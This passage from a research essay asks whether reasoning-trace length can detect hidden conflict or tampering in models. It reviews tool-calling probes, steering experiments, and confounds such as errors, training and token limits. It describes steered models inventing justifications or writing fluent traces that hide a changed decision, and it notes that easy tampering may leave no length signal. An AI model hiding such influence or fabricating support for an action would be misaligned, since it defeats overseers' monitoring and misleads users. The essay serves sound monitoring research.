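A probe that predicts a decision much more accurately than the text alone might still be detecting a judgement about the request rather than a choice of action. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes predicted whether a request needed a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. But when the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before acting, its tool-calling score fell from 79.5 to 31.2 percent, while the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.9. *ASA* (2026) also reports that a model may not call a tool even when a probe predicts almost perfectly whether one is necessary.

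Researchers can check whether a probe reads the model's decision or what the request needs by testing it on requests where the model does the wrong thing. A probe that reads the decision should predict the wrong action, while one that reads what the request needs should predict the right one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) partly addresses this by training separate probes for whether a tool is needed and whether the model calls one.

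Steering alone can't separate a decision to call a tool from a judgement that the request needs one, because pushing the activations towards either should make the model call more tools. Cox and colleagues accept a similar ambiguity in their own probes, which they think detect general concepts such as "implausible". They argue that such a concept can reasonably be called an early answer when it is enough to determine what the model will say. This is a sensible standard for studying conflict too, because something that would determine the action by itself can compete with whatever favours a different action.

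### Easy choices and the early dip

Whether to call a tool is a choice between two options, and often an easy one, but the small number of options doesn't seem to be the main reason that probes work. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that researchers could use the activations of 12 models to predict which of several tools each model would choose, and could switch the choice with 77 to 100 percent accuracy on simple prompts. These experiments did not test decisions made before a reasoning trace.

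Difficulty has a larger effect on probe accuracy. Cox and colleagues' probes were weakest on logical deduction, and Boppana and colleagues' were much less accurate at the start of hard science questions than at the start of easy ones. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), probes predicting whether a tool was needed at individual steps of longer tasks were wrong 25 percent of the time for GPT-OSS and 29 percent for Gemma. An AUROC above 0.90 on short requests is therefore a poor predictor of how well a probe will work on harder decisions.

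The dip about 5 percent into the trace could mean that the model reconsiders, or that the decision is still there but no longer readable from the token the probe uses. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained a new probe for each position, so the dip doesn't come from applying a probe at a position it wasn't trained on. But each probe reads only one token, which may mostly carry information about the next few words. The model can still draw on the activations of every earlier token, including those from just before the trace.

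Boppana and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how many tokens it reads. On four-option questions, a probe that read single tokens at any point in DeepSeek-R1's trace was right 32 percent of the time, close to the 28 percent for a probe trained on random labels. A probe that combined all the tokens so far was right 88 percent of the time.

Reading all the tokens up to the dip would therefore be a good control. Another would be to stop the trace at the dip and make the model act immediately. The dip would reflect a change in how the activations encode the decision if the model's actions still matched the first reading, but if many of them differed, the model would be reconsidering. The paper reports neither test for tool calls.

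### When there is something to oppose

A model can reasonably be said to have made an early decision if a probe predicts its action better than the words of the prompt do, including when the action is wrong. The model should also take the same action when it has to respond immediately, and steering along the probe's direction should change the action more than steering equally hard in an unrelated direction. A decision that passes these tests could conflict with pressure toward a different action, but it could also be so weak that the model abandons it as soon as it reads a good argument against it.

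The evidence for tool calls in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B meets some of these conditions. The probes work and steering can change the action, but there is no comparison with the words and no test of an immediate response. For "Baby Shark", it is reasonable to say that Qwen3-4B was leaning against a tool call before it began to write. For a hard logic problem, or Qwen3-8B's choice of whether to speak, there may be no early decision, and the model may just need a long trace to reach one.

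*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes what may be a case where a model's reasoning overcame its early leaning without any steering. Qwen3-8B had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but 194 of its 204 recommendations were to walk. Jo used another language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen3-8B's leaning just before it gave its recommendation. In five of six runs that ended with "drive", the reading was "walk". On unrelated prompts, the reading was "walk" only 17 percent of the time.

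Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it. But six runs is a very small sample, and the model was about to write "drive" when Jo took the readings. The readings may show only that the model associates short distances with walking, not that it had ever decided to walk.

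## Reasoning length when an early decision is pushed from inside

Esakkiraja and colleagues' steering experiments come closest to the case a detector of hidden conflict would face. The prompt stays the same, the model usually leans towards an action before it writes anything, and the steering pushes it the other way from inside. The researchers also counted tokens, so we can check whether the push made the reasoning traces longer.

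### Pushing for and against a tool call

The steering vector is the tool-calling one from the "Baby Shark" example, taken from activations just before the trace. Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted it to push the model away from calling a tool (suppression) and added it to push the model towards calling one (injection). They tested each push on 100 held-out requests, for two models and two benchmarks. The strength was 12, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where it was 30.

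In flipped cases the model's final action changed, and in resisted cases it didn't. The lengths below are average tokens per trace, without and with steering. The last column combines both groups, weighted by the number of cases in each.

| Model and benchmark | Push | Flipped, of 100 | Flipped: tokens | Flipped: ratio | Resisted: tokens | Resisted: ratio | All 100: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
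| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Suppression | 45 | 537 → 741 | 1.38 | 208 → 477 | 2.30 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Injection | 62 | 420 → 735 | 1.75 | 158 → 156 | 0.98 | 1.61 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Suppression | 11 | 1,062 → 1,606 | 1.51 | 678 → 645 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Injection | 21 | 542 → 568 | 1.05 | 261 → 365 | 1.40 | 1.27 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Suppression | 26 | 442 → 791 | 1.79 | 266 → 474 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
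| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Injection | 53 | 431 → 598 | 1.39 | 307 → 305 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Suppression | 58 | 623 → 1,262 | 2.02 | 259 → 565 | 2.18 | 2.06 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Injection | 79 | 716 → 959 | 1.34 | 709 → 819 | 1.16 | 1.30 |

Steering changed between 11% and 79% of actions. It changed GLM-Z1-9B's actions more often on BFCL than on When2Call, but the two rates aren't comparable because the steering was two and a half times as strong on BFCL.

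### Which traces got longer

The average reasoning trace got longer in all eight conditions, by 4 to 106 percent. This is the safest comparison in the table because it covers every request. Sorting requests by outcome compares groups that may have differed before steering.

Across the 16 sorted groups, the length ratios run from 0.95 to 2.30. Reasoning grew by at least 16 percent in twelve groups and hardly changed in length in the other four. Two of those four are the resisted injections in Qwen3-4B, with ratios of 0.98 and 1.00. In one resisted injection, the user asked for an application's name and version, which none of the available functions could provide. The probe's estimated chance of a tool call was less than one in a hundred million. Under steering, the model wrote that it needed to use a weather function, which wasn't on the list, then went through the available functions and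 declined, as it had without steering. The push towards a tool call seems to have given the model little to reason about when no tool fitted the request.

The 21 flipped injections in GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call are a bigger problem for using length as a warning, because the push changed what the model did but the average trace grew by only 5 percent. In the fourth group, GLM-Z1-9B's resisted suppressions on the same benchmark, traces got slightly shorter.

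In all eight comparisons, the cases that flipped under steering already had longer traces without it than the cases that resisted. For Qwen3-4B's suppressions on When2Call, flipped cases averaged 537 tokens and resisted cases 208. The closest comparison was GLM-Z1-9B's injections on BFCL, where the averages were 716 and 709. This is probably because a model reasons longer about requests where its early decision is weak, and a weak decision is easier to change.

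This makes a raw token count misleading. Qwen3-4B's resisted suppressions on When2Call averaged 477 tokens with steering, while the requests that flipped under steering averaged 537 without it. Someone who saw only those two averages and assumed that steering lengthens traces would mistake the unsteered group for the steered one. Flipped traces were also longer than resisted ones after steering in every comparison, but much of that gap existed before steering. The ratios show no consistent difference, as they were higher for flipped cases in five comparisons, once by only 0.01, and higher for resisted cases in three.

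These are ratios of averages, so the longest traces count the most. The 11 flipped suppressions in GLM-Z1-9B gained a total of about 6,000 tokens, and one very long trace could account for all of that. The results for larger groups are more reliable, but the table doesn't show how much individual traces varied.

### What the extra text contained

Suppression often made the model dwell on minor details. One user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, and the probe gave a 0.9992 probability of a tool call. Without steering, the model took five sentences to choose the right function and call it. With steering, it cited the example "New York, NY" in the function's description and treated the missing state in the user's request as a possible problem. Its trace was 2.87 times as long and ended with a request for more information from the user.

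A request for the weather in Quintana Roo, Mexico, led to similar hesitation. The steered model's reasoning covered whether the function would accept a state instead of a city and the option of asking about Cancun or Tulum, but the model then made exactly the call it had made without steering. The steered trace was 3.57 times as long. The probe reading was almost the same as in the previous example, where the decision did flip.

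To see how common such behaviour was, Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compare each steered response with the original. The judges chose one of six descriptions for the change:

- *Inflated deliberation* is much more hedging or re-evaluation than before.
- *Decision instability* is visible wavering between actions.
- *Invented support* is a made-up fact, default value or user intention that justifies the action.
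- *Overridden constraint* is an objection that the model states and then dismisses for a weak reason.
- *Seamless divergence* is a different action with fluent reasoning and no visible conflict.
- *No meaningful difference* covers the rest.

The judges agreed on 602 of the 800 pairs. Adding those up over both models and both benchmarks gives these counts:

| | Flipped suppression | Resisted suppression | Flipped injection | Resisted injection |
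|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated deliberation | 29 | 76 | 0 | 28 |
| Decision instability | 32 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Invented support | 4 | 1 | 108 | 3 |
| Overridden constraint | 0 | 0 | 48 | 1 |
| Seamless divergence | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| No meaningful difference | 0 | 119 | 0 | 120 |
| Total | 88 | 199 | 161 | 154 |

The judges saw extra deliberation or wavering in 61 of the 88 cases where suppression changed the action, and invented support or an overridden constraint in 156 of the 161 where injection changed it. This difference makes sense because a model can always find something unclear in a request to avoid a tool call, but to make a call that the request doesn't justify, it has to supply the justification itself, as Qwen3-4B did when it decided that setting the volume might be a way to play "Baby Shark".

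The flipped injections matter most for interpreting length. The judges never labelled them as inflated deliberation, yet Qwen3-4B's traces still grew by 75 percent on one benchmark and 39 percent on the other. Some of the added text probably argued for the new action without defending the old one. A model whose training made it call tools too eagerly might write the same long justification, even if nothing inside it opposed the call. So even when steering lengthens a trace, the length may come from how hard the action is to justify.

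The judging has two weaknesses. The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, so they may have looked for signs of a struggle. Their descriptions also depend partly on length, because a response could count as having no meaningful difference only if it was about as long as the original. The counts are a useful guide to what the longer traces contained, but they aren't separate evidence that steering causes hesitation.

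### Would any push have done the same?

Esakkiraja and colleagues report a control that uses an unrelated direction to test how often actions flip, but they report no such control for reasoning length. This leaves at least two other possible explanations for the longer traces.

One possible explanation is that the tool-calling vector overlaps with a direction that controls length. A confidence direction is one example, since *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering a model to be less confident lengthens its responses. But with such an overlap, adding the vector and subtracting it should have opposite effects on length. Instead, injection and suppression both lengthened the average trace, in both models and on both benchmarks. Overlap might have made some ratios larger and others smaller, but it's unlikely to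 be the main explanation.

The other possibility is that any disturbance makes a reasoning model hesitate. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a direction that makes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B go back and reconsider. As one control, they added random noise to the model's activations. The noise alone made "wait" a larger share of the words in its traces, though the direction they had found did so more. Random noise doesn't favour one answer over another, so the extra hesitation didn't need a competing decision.

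This is suggestive, but Ward and colleagues tested only one model and measured the share of "wait" words, not length. They also reported only informally that the text stayed coherent. The tool-calling results provide some evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, that every push of a given size lengthens traces, because traces did not grow in Qwen3-4B's 85 resisted injections. It could still be that disturbance lengthens traces only when the model was unsure to begin with.

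Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) provide a better-controlled comparison for changes to the trace itself in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct traces from nine open-weight reasoning models, cut them off at one of five points, altered the text there and let the model continue. They used only problems that all nine models could solve. The changes in length below exclude the inserted text.

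| Change to the trace | Median change in length over nine models | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of everything so far | −37% | −62% to +331% |
| Correct step written by another model | +6% | 0% to +404% |
| Wrong step written by another model | +16% | +9% to +390% |
| Random characters scattered through the last step | +18% | +6% to +502% |
| False mathematical fact | +20% | +11% to +392% |
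| Opening of a trace on another subject | +35% | +21% to +441% |
| Unrelated paragraph from Wikipedia | +158% | +53% to +665% |

The same model wrote both the correct and the wrong steps, so comparing them mostly isolates the effect of opposing the original reasoning. In eight of the nine models, the wrong step added more length than the correct one, typically by about 10 percentage points. Opposing the original reasoning therefore seems to lengthen traces, but only modestly here.

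In all nine models, the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the trace far more than a wrong step or a false fact did, though it had nothing to do with the answer. In one example, a model solving a problem about a two-digit number wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and then returned to the problem. Part of the difference may come from the design, because the paragraph replaced the last step of the trace, which the model may then have had to work out again, while the wrong step came after it. Still, an interruption can make a trace much longer without favouring a rival answer. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, even a correct step made the trace about five times as long.

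Strong steering can also lengthen a trace without adding any reasoning. Beyond a moderate strength, the models in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* got stuck repeating the same steps. At low strengths this happened in less than 1 percent of runs. Research that uses length to study conflict needs to check for repetition first, because a few looping traces can greatly raise the average length.

An experimenter could test whether opposition or disturbance lengthens the traces by pushing the model towards what it was already going to do. If opposition is the cause, this push should leave the traces the same length or shorten them. If disturbance is the cause, it should lengthen them about as much as an opposing push of the same size. The test could use the same 100 requests and the same vector with its sign reversed.

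### When the push wins easily

All of this assumes that a stronger push produces more conflict and so a longer trace. The drift diffusion model suggests otherwise. Steering throughout the trace is a bit like adding a constant push to the evidence, so suppose that a choice has a drift of $v$ in favour of the original action and the steering adds a push of $u$ against it. The earlier formula for the mean decision time, which *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* also uses, then applies with $v-u$ in place of $v$. With $a = 1$, $s = 1$ and $v = 2$, the results are:

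| Opposing push $u$ | Net drift | Original action survives | Mean time | Ratio to no push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 2.07 |
| 3 | −1 | 12% | 0.76 | 1.58 |
| 4 | −2 | 2% | 0.48 | 1.00 |

A push of 4 reverses the decision almost every time, and the decision takes no longer than it would with no push. A push of 6 would halve the time. Decisions are slowest when the push and the original leaning are evenly matched. If models behave like this, reasoning length would be a fairly good sign of a push that nearly failed or nearly succeeded, but a poor sign of one that succeeded easily, which is presumably the kind someone tampering with a model would want.

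The same model accounts for the longer unsteered traces in flipped cases. Without a push, a choice with a drift of 1 takes 0.76 units of time, and one with a drift of 2 takes 0.48. An opposing push of 2 overturns the weaker choice 88 percent of the time and the stronger one half the time. The weaker choice takes the same time as before, since its drift goes from 1 to −1, while the stronger one takes twice as long. GLM-Z1-9B's injections on When2Call loosely resemble this pattern, with a ratio of 1.05 for flipped cases and 1.40 for resisted ones.

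Other results fit less well. For a single request, this version of the model predicts the same average time whether or not the original action survives. Qwen3-4B's suppressions on BFCL match this almost exactly, at 1.79 and 1.78, but its injections on When2Call don't, at 1.75 and 0.98. The model also can't explain why resisted injections didn't slow down at all, unless the push was tiny compared with the original leaning, or most of a short trace consists of things like restating the request and listing the tools. The letter-counting experiment showed that reasoning models may not stop at a boundary at all.

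The tool-calling data don't show whether reasoning length rises and then falls as the push gets stronger, because the lengths come from only one strength for each model and benchmark. Measuring length at several strengths on the same requests would show whether it does, as long as the traces didn't start looping before they got shorter.

Experiments on monkeys show that an internal push can speed up or slow down a decision. In one session in *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, researchers ran a current through the subthalamic nucleus while a monkey judged which way something was moving. The current shifted the monkey's choices and made its responses faster. In *Effects of Microstimulation in the Anterior Intraparietal Area during Three-Dimensional Shape Categorization*, stimulating neurons that respond most strongly to one kind of shape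 could delay even choices of that shape, by as much as 30 milliseconds. The delay disappeared at the sites most closely linked to the monkeys' choices, which suggests that it came from activity unrelated to shape. Response time therefore doesn't reliably show whether a push changed a decision or opposed it.

Language models can also change an answer without arguing for the change. When Cox and colleagues steered models towards wrong answers, some responses reasoned correctly and then gave the opposite conclusion. One model, asked whether it was plausible that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, wrote "We know limes are the cheapest" and then concluded that the statement was implausible. In a random sample of 200 responses with steered wrong answers, a judge found 40 of this kind and 47 in which the model invented a false premise to support the answer. Most of the rest had both false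 premises and a conclusion that didn't follow.

These weren't reasoning models, and the steering may have changed their final answers directly. A reader who checked whether the conclusion followed would catch the limes example, but counting tokens probably wouldn't reveal the problem. Reading can also miss a conflict, since *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) found that internal edits could leave models with fluent traces that showed no sign of one.

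### When a model corrects itself

The clearest cases of resistance to steering come from McKenzie and colleagues, whose model drifted from probability to body positions and then corrected itself. They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet or change a bike tire, and steered each answer towards an unrelated subject. They set the strength of each steering direction so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

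Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted in 7.4 percent of its steered responses. About half of those second attempts were better than the first, which gives the 3.8 percent recovery rate. The other four models, all smaller, recovered in less than 1 percent of responses. No model restarted without steering, so a restart on these questions was strong evidence of steering, but more than nine in ten steered responses contained no restart.

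This wouldn't carry over directly to reasoning models, whose traces often include doubts about the reasoning so far even when no one interferes. Von Recum and colleagues found such doubts in about 15 percent of sentences in undisturbed traces.

McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at ten strengths, and successful corrections were most common at intermediate strengths, peaking slightly below their usual setting. Weak steering left little to correct, and strong steering made the output repetitive. The peak resembles the one in the diffusion table, but the fall at high strengths has a different cause. The diffusion model predicts a quick, clean switch to the new answer, while Llama-3.3-70B's output often became incoherent.

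McKenzie and colleagues also tested what the model was reacting to. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic responses and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the beginning of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model on the same prompts. About 95 percent of the unsteered model's corrections were improvements, compared with about half under steering. Reading what it had already written was enough for the model to notice the problem, without detecting anything unusual in its activations, and steering made it less likely to notice.

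Why the model stayed on topic after correcting itself is harder to explain, because the steering continued. In another test, the researchers gave the steered model an on-topic opening of the same length as its own corrected text. This raised the relevance of what followed from 8.7 to 30.4, but text from real corrections scored 54.5. The wording of a real correction may keep the model on topic better, or something internal may also be counteracting the steering.

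Some evidence supports an internal contribution. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 internal features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic responses. Switching them off reduced the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, while switching off randomly chosen similar features didn't reduce it. But about half of the 26 weren't more active when the text was off topic, so they don't form a simple detector of interference.

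If tool calls work the same way, longer traces may be weaker evidence of hidden conflict than they seem. Steering might put a single doubt into the trace, such as whether Pleasanton needs a state, and the model might then write several hundred tokens about it because it's on the page. The extra length would come from a conflict that anyone reading the trace could see. An experimenter could check this by copying the first few sentences of a steered trace into the same model without steering. The written doubt would be enough to explain the length if the rest of the trace was just as long, but if the length went back to normal, the continued steering would be responsible.

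## Other reasons why a model reasons for longer

A model may produce a long trace because it was in conflict, or just because it was stuck, unsure, trained to write a lot or told to be thorough. The argument's third premise is that researchers can measure these other causes or hold them fixed.

### Traces that end in a wrong answer

Models tend to write more when they get a problem wrong. Wang studied this with data that de Varda and colleagues had released on ARC puzzles, intuitive questions about short stories, and relational reasoning. On ARC puzzles, the models' failed traces were about 2.2 times as long as their successful ones. Much of that gap arises because harder puzzles both take more writing and produce more mistakes.

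To remove the effect of difficulty, Wang gave each problem its own baseline. In simplified form, the equation is

$$\log t_i = \gamma_{\text{problem}} + \beta c_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the length of an attempt in tokens or seconds, $\gamma$ is the usual log length for that problem, and $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $\beta$ is negative, failed attempts are longer than successful attempts at the same problem. Converting the estimates to percentages gives these results:

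| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | Successes 27% longer | Failures 26% longer |
| Intuitive questions | Successes 11% longer (could be chance) | Failures 39% longer |
| Relational reasoning, people and models analysed separately | Successes 52% longer | Successes 36% longer |
| Relational reasoning, analysed together | Successes 60% longer | Failures 65% longer |

On the relational problems, the separate and joint analyses give opposite results for models. The separate analysis takes each problem's baseline only from the models' own traces, while the joint analysis takes it mostly from people, who contributed far more attempts. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so neither analysis is strong evidence.

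The data also contain only one trace per model for each problem, so the 26 percent comes from comparing models that failed a puzzle with other models that solved it. It doesn't show that a given model, such as DeepSeek-R1, writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same one.

Failed ARC traces also had 0.43 more hedges, such as "wait" or "actually", per 1,000 characters than successful traces of the same length. In failed relational traces, the rate of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher than in successful ones.

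People seem to give up sooner, at least some of the time. In the fastest quarter of failed human attempts at ARC puzzles, the median number of changes to the grid was 16, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Wang explains the difference between people and models with a rule from economics, under which another step is worth taking as long as

$$E[V_{t+1} - V_t] > \kappa.$$

Here $V_t$ is the value of stopping now with the best answer so far, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for one more step. Someone who sees no way forward expects little from another step and stops. A model will keep writing if its training favours further steps whether or not they help, or penalises them only slightly. This can produce a very long trace even when no rival answer is active.

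This complicates the steering results, because steering that makes a model take the wrong action may also leave it without a good argument. The lack of one could have lengthened the trace, although the wrong action couldn't have, since it comes afterwards. A control would be to compare steered traces that end in a wrong action with unsteered traces that end in the same wrong action on the same request. This requires many runs of each request, because a model that usually declines to play "Baby Shark" will rarely make the volume call without steering.

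### Length as a sign of low confidence

Wrong answers tend to be longer, so researchers have tested length as a measure of confidence. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had eight open-weight models answer 1,171 problems eight times each. On MATH-500, a benchmark of competition maths problems, a wrong answer was longer than a correct one 84 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the model (an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929). On the other four benchmarks, the AUROC was lower for every model, by 0.079 to 0.220.

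The drop seems to come mostly from multiple-choice questions. Length had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on the three benchmarks with open answers, but between 0.521 and 0.798 on the two with multiple choice. Althoubi attributes this to the answer format, but the subject also differs, since the open questions are all maths.

Lucky guesses account for some of the difference. If a model's accuracy is $a$ and guessing succeeds with probability $c$, the model knows the answer to a share $K = (a-c)/(1-c)$ of the questions. A lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, so the AUROC of any confidence signal can't exceed

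$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}.$$

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6 percent of a set of hard four-option science questions correctly. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew only 18 percent of the answers, and even a perfect measure of its confidence would predict which answers were right with an AUROC of only 0.735. A weak result for reasoning length on such questions may therefore be due more to guessing than to a flaw in length as a measure.

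Length was just as informative without reasoning mode. Its average AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.872 for the four models in reasoning mode and 0.878 for the four without it. Two Qwen3 models were in both groups, with thinking mode on in one and off in the other, so the comparison doesn't only reflect differences between model families.

*U-Space* reports a weaker relationship between length and error. In pooled results from three newer reasoning models, the median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. But the lengths overlapped heavily, and length predicted errors with an average AUROC of only 0.686. If log lengths are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and the two are equally common, the best length cut-off would classify 63 percent of answers correctly.

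These results make it harder to infer conflict from reasoning length. The models in *U-Space* got 20 to 35 percent of the questions wrong without any tampering. If tampering affected one answer in a thousand, ordinary mistakes would outnumber tampered answers by hundreds to one, and many of those mistakes would have long traces.

An experimenter could compare only prompts on which the model is similarly uncertain. A simple measure of uncertainty is how often the model gives the same answer across repeated runs of the same prompt. The experimenter should measure this without steering. Conflict probably makes a model less certain, so matching steered and unsteered runs on uncertainty would remove part of the effect the experiment is meant to detect.

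Length can also change while confidence stays much the same. In another test, *U-Space* gave Gemma 4 easy questions such as "What color is snow?", filled its trace with 0 to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on), and checked that its answer stayed the same. An internal measure of doubt, taken at the end of the trace, changed modestly and then levelled off. Measures that add up uncertainty over every token kept rising because there were more tokens. Researchers who want to match traces on uncertainty therefore need a measure that doesn't automatically rise with length.

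### Training, settings and token limits

Under Wang's stopping rule, training can change the length of a trace by changing the penalty for another step. *SHAPE* (2026) describes a training method that does this on purpose by discounting the reward for longer solutions, a discount the paper calls a "reasoning tax". The resulting model used fewer tokens at all five difficulty levels in the test.

Smaller changes to the reward also affect reasoning length. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares models trained with different rewards on the same questions. The median response was 5,304 tokens for one model and 5,017.5 for another, a 6 percent difference. An operator who updates a model therefore needs a new baseline for reasoning length.

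A model's training examples can make the length of its reasoning hard to interpret. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to do a longer task that involved both adding and squaring. The researchers blame training examples that people assembled without rules about how long to think. Most of the ten models in the study did write more as a task got harder, so the article's title overstates the problem. But none of them passed a second test, which required the reasoning for two combined questions to be about as long as the total for the same questions asked separately, so an operator can't reliably estimate how long a trace should be by breaking a request into parts.

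Models also differ in whether the length of their reasoning depends on the problem. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) argues that DeepSeek-R1 writes more when it struggles, so the same problem can get a short trace on one run and a long one on another. The paper describes length in QwQ and Qwen3 as a "stable stylistic default". This fits Arthur's finding that trace length in one Qwen3 model matched human response times less closely than in most other reasoning models. But a stylistic default can't fully explain trace length in Qwen3-4B, because steering lengthened that model's average trace by more than 60 percent on When2Call with the prompts unchanged.

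Users can sometimes set the amount of reasoning. The Decoder mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model with an adjustable reasoning budget. In Hu and Wang's experiment, the three effort settings in GPT-OSS made little difference to length, but that may not hold for other models. Requests for detail or brevity in the prompt also affect length. An operator can easily control for all of these by recording the settings and the prompt and comparing only traces that share them.

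Token limits have the opposite effect, because they cut reasoning short. In the reward study, 12 to 14 percent of the two models' responses reached or passed the limit of 16,384 tokens. If steering would have doubled a trace from 10,000 tokens to 20,000, the limit would reduce the length ratio from 2 to about 1.6. Averaged over many such traces, the effect of steering would look smaller than it was.

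### Questions with no valid answer

Some prompts produce long traces because there is no answer for the model to find. *DNR Bench* (Hashemi, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2025) contains 150 prompts that people handle easily but that lead models to reason needlessly. Some refer to documents that don't exist, and others leave out information needed for the answer. Reasoning models produced up to 70 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, which doesn't write a separate trace.

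Much of that gap exists because reasoning models reason and GPT-4o doesn't. The effect of instructions is more useful because it is measured on the same models and the same questions. When the prompt told the models how to respond, including that they could decline to answer, the ratio fell to between 2 and 20. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that models may recognise that a question has no answer and keep working on it anyway.

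One of their questions is about a recipe with 200 mL of milk. The batter takes 60 percent, and the frosting and glaze share the rest equally, but the frosting uses 70 mL. The task is to work out how much milk goes in the glaze. An equal share of the remaining 80 mL is 40 mL, but subtracting the frosting's 70 mL leaves 10 mL. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 quickly identified the contradiction, then continued reasoning about it.

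The recipe is a prompt conflict, because different parts of the question favour 40 and 10. A question about a missing document can also lead to a long trace, even though nothing in it favours one answer over another, so a researcher studying conflict should analyse the two cases separately. As a control, the researcher can also tell the model that it may decline to answer. If the trace becomes much shorter, it was probably long because the model kept looking for an answer.

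Impossible requests don't always make a model reason for longer. In the tool-calling experiments, Qwen3-4B's unsteered traces on When2Call averaged about 320 tokens when it didn't call a tool and 356 when it did. Declining may be easy when the model has a short list of functions to check and none of them fits.

### Directions that control length

Several groups have found directions in a model's activations that change how much it writes. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that such directions are active after a model has processed the question and before it writes anything. A trace may therefore be long partly because of activations that were present before the model began writing.

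Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, studied how one of these directions works. They gave two small reasoning models 200 maths problems, once with a request for detailed reasoning and once with a request for concise reasoning, and took the difference between the activations as the direction. They then steered the models along it in a block of early-to-middle layers (layers 8 to 15 of 28 in one model). Steering towards detail lengthened the responses, and steering towards brevity shortened them.

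In later layers, a push towards detail made words like "but" and "however" more likely relative to "so" and "therefore". In the final layers, it raised the probability of "wait". Du and colleagues describe this as competition between turning points and summaries. This internal competition lengthens a trace, but it is between continuing and finishing, so it could happen while only one answer is active.

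A direction for reasoning length can be largely separate from how the model represents a problem's difficulty. *Separable Representations of Task Complexity and Deliberation in Reasoning Language Models* started with a similar contrast between prompts, then removed the parts of the direction that reflected writing style or instruction following. It found no overlap between what remained and that representation. Steering against the direction cut reasoning by up to 22 percent on maths and science questions, and accuracy changed by only about 1 percent in most settings.

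The same method could remove length from a tool-calling vector. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the steering vector and $\mathbf{u}$ is a length direction scaled to have a length of 1, then

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u})\,\mathbf{u}$$

still pushes towards or away from a tool call but no longer pushes directly along $\mathbf{u}$. If $\mathbf{v}'$ lengthens traces as much as $\mathbf{v}$ does, an overlap with $\mathbf{u}$ isn't the reason. This wouldn't hide a real effect of conflict, because the model's activations could still move along $\mathbf{u}$ later on as a result of the conflict.

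Without that experiment, the two directions of steering give a rough estimate of the overlap. Suppose that a push in either direction multiplies length by $r$ through opposition or disturbance, and that overlap multiplies it by a further $q$ for suppression and divides it by $q$ for injection. For Qwen3-4B on BFCL, the ratios were 1.78 for suppression and 1.24 for injection, which gives

$$r = \sqrt{1.78 \times 1.24} \approx 1.49, \qquad q = \sqrt{1.78/1.24} \approx 1.20.$$

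So overlap could account for a 20 percent change in reasoning length, but 49 percent would remain unexplained. This estimate is crude because suppression and injection used different requests, and reasoning may have been easier to lengthen on one set than the other.

Strong steering can also make a model reason for longer by causing loops. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, loops became a problem from a steering strength of about 0.8. Du and colleagues also found that very strong steering damaged the models' language.

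Researchers can catch loops by measuring how often short sequences of words recur, but they shouldn't throw out every repetitive trace, because Wang's failed relational traces were repetitive too, and nobody had steered those models. Researchers would do better to report the results with and without the repetitive traces.

### How much length varies by chance

A model's reasoning length also varies between runs of the same prompt, because the model usually picks each token at random from a range of likely ones. One early choice can lead to much longer reasoning.

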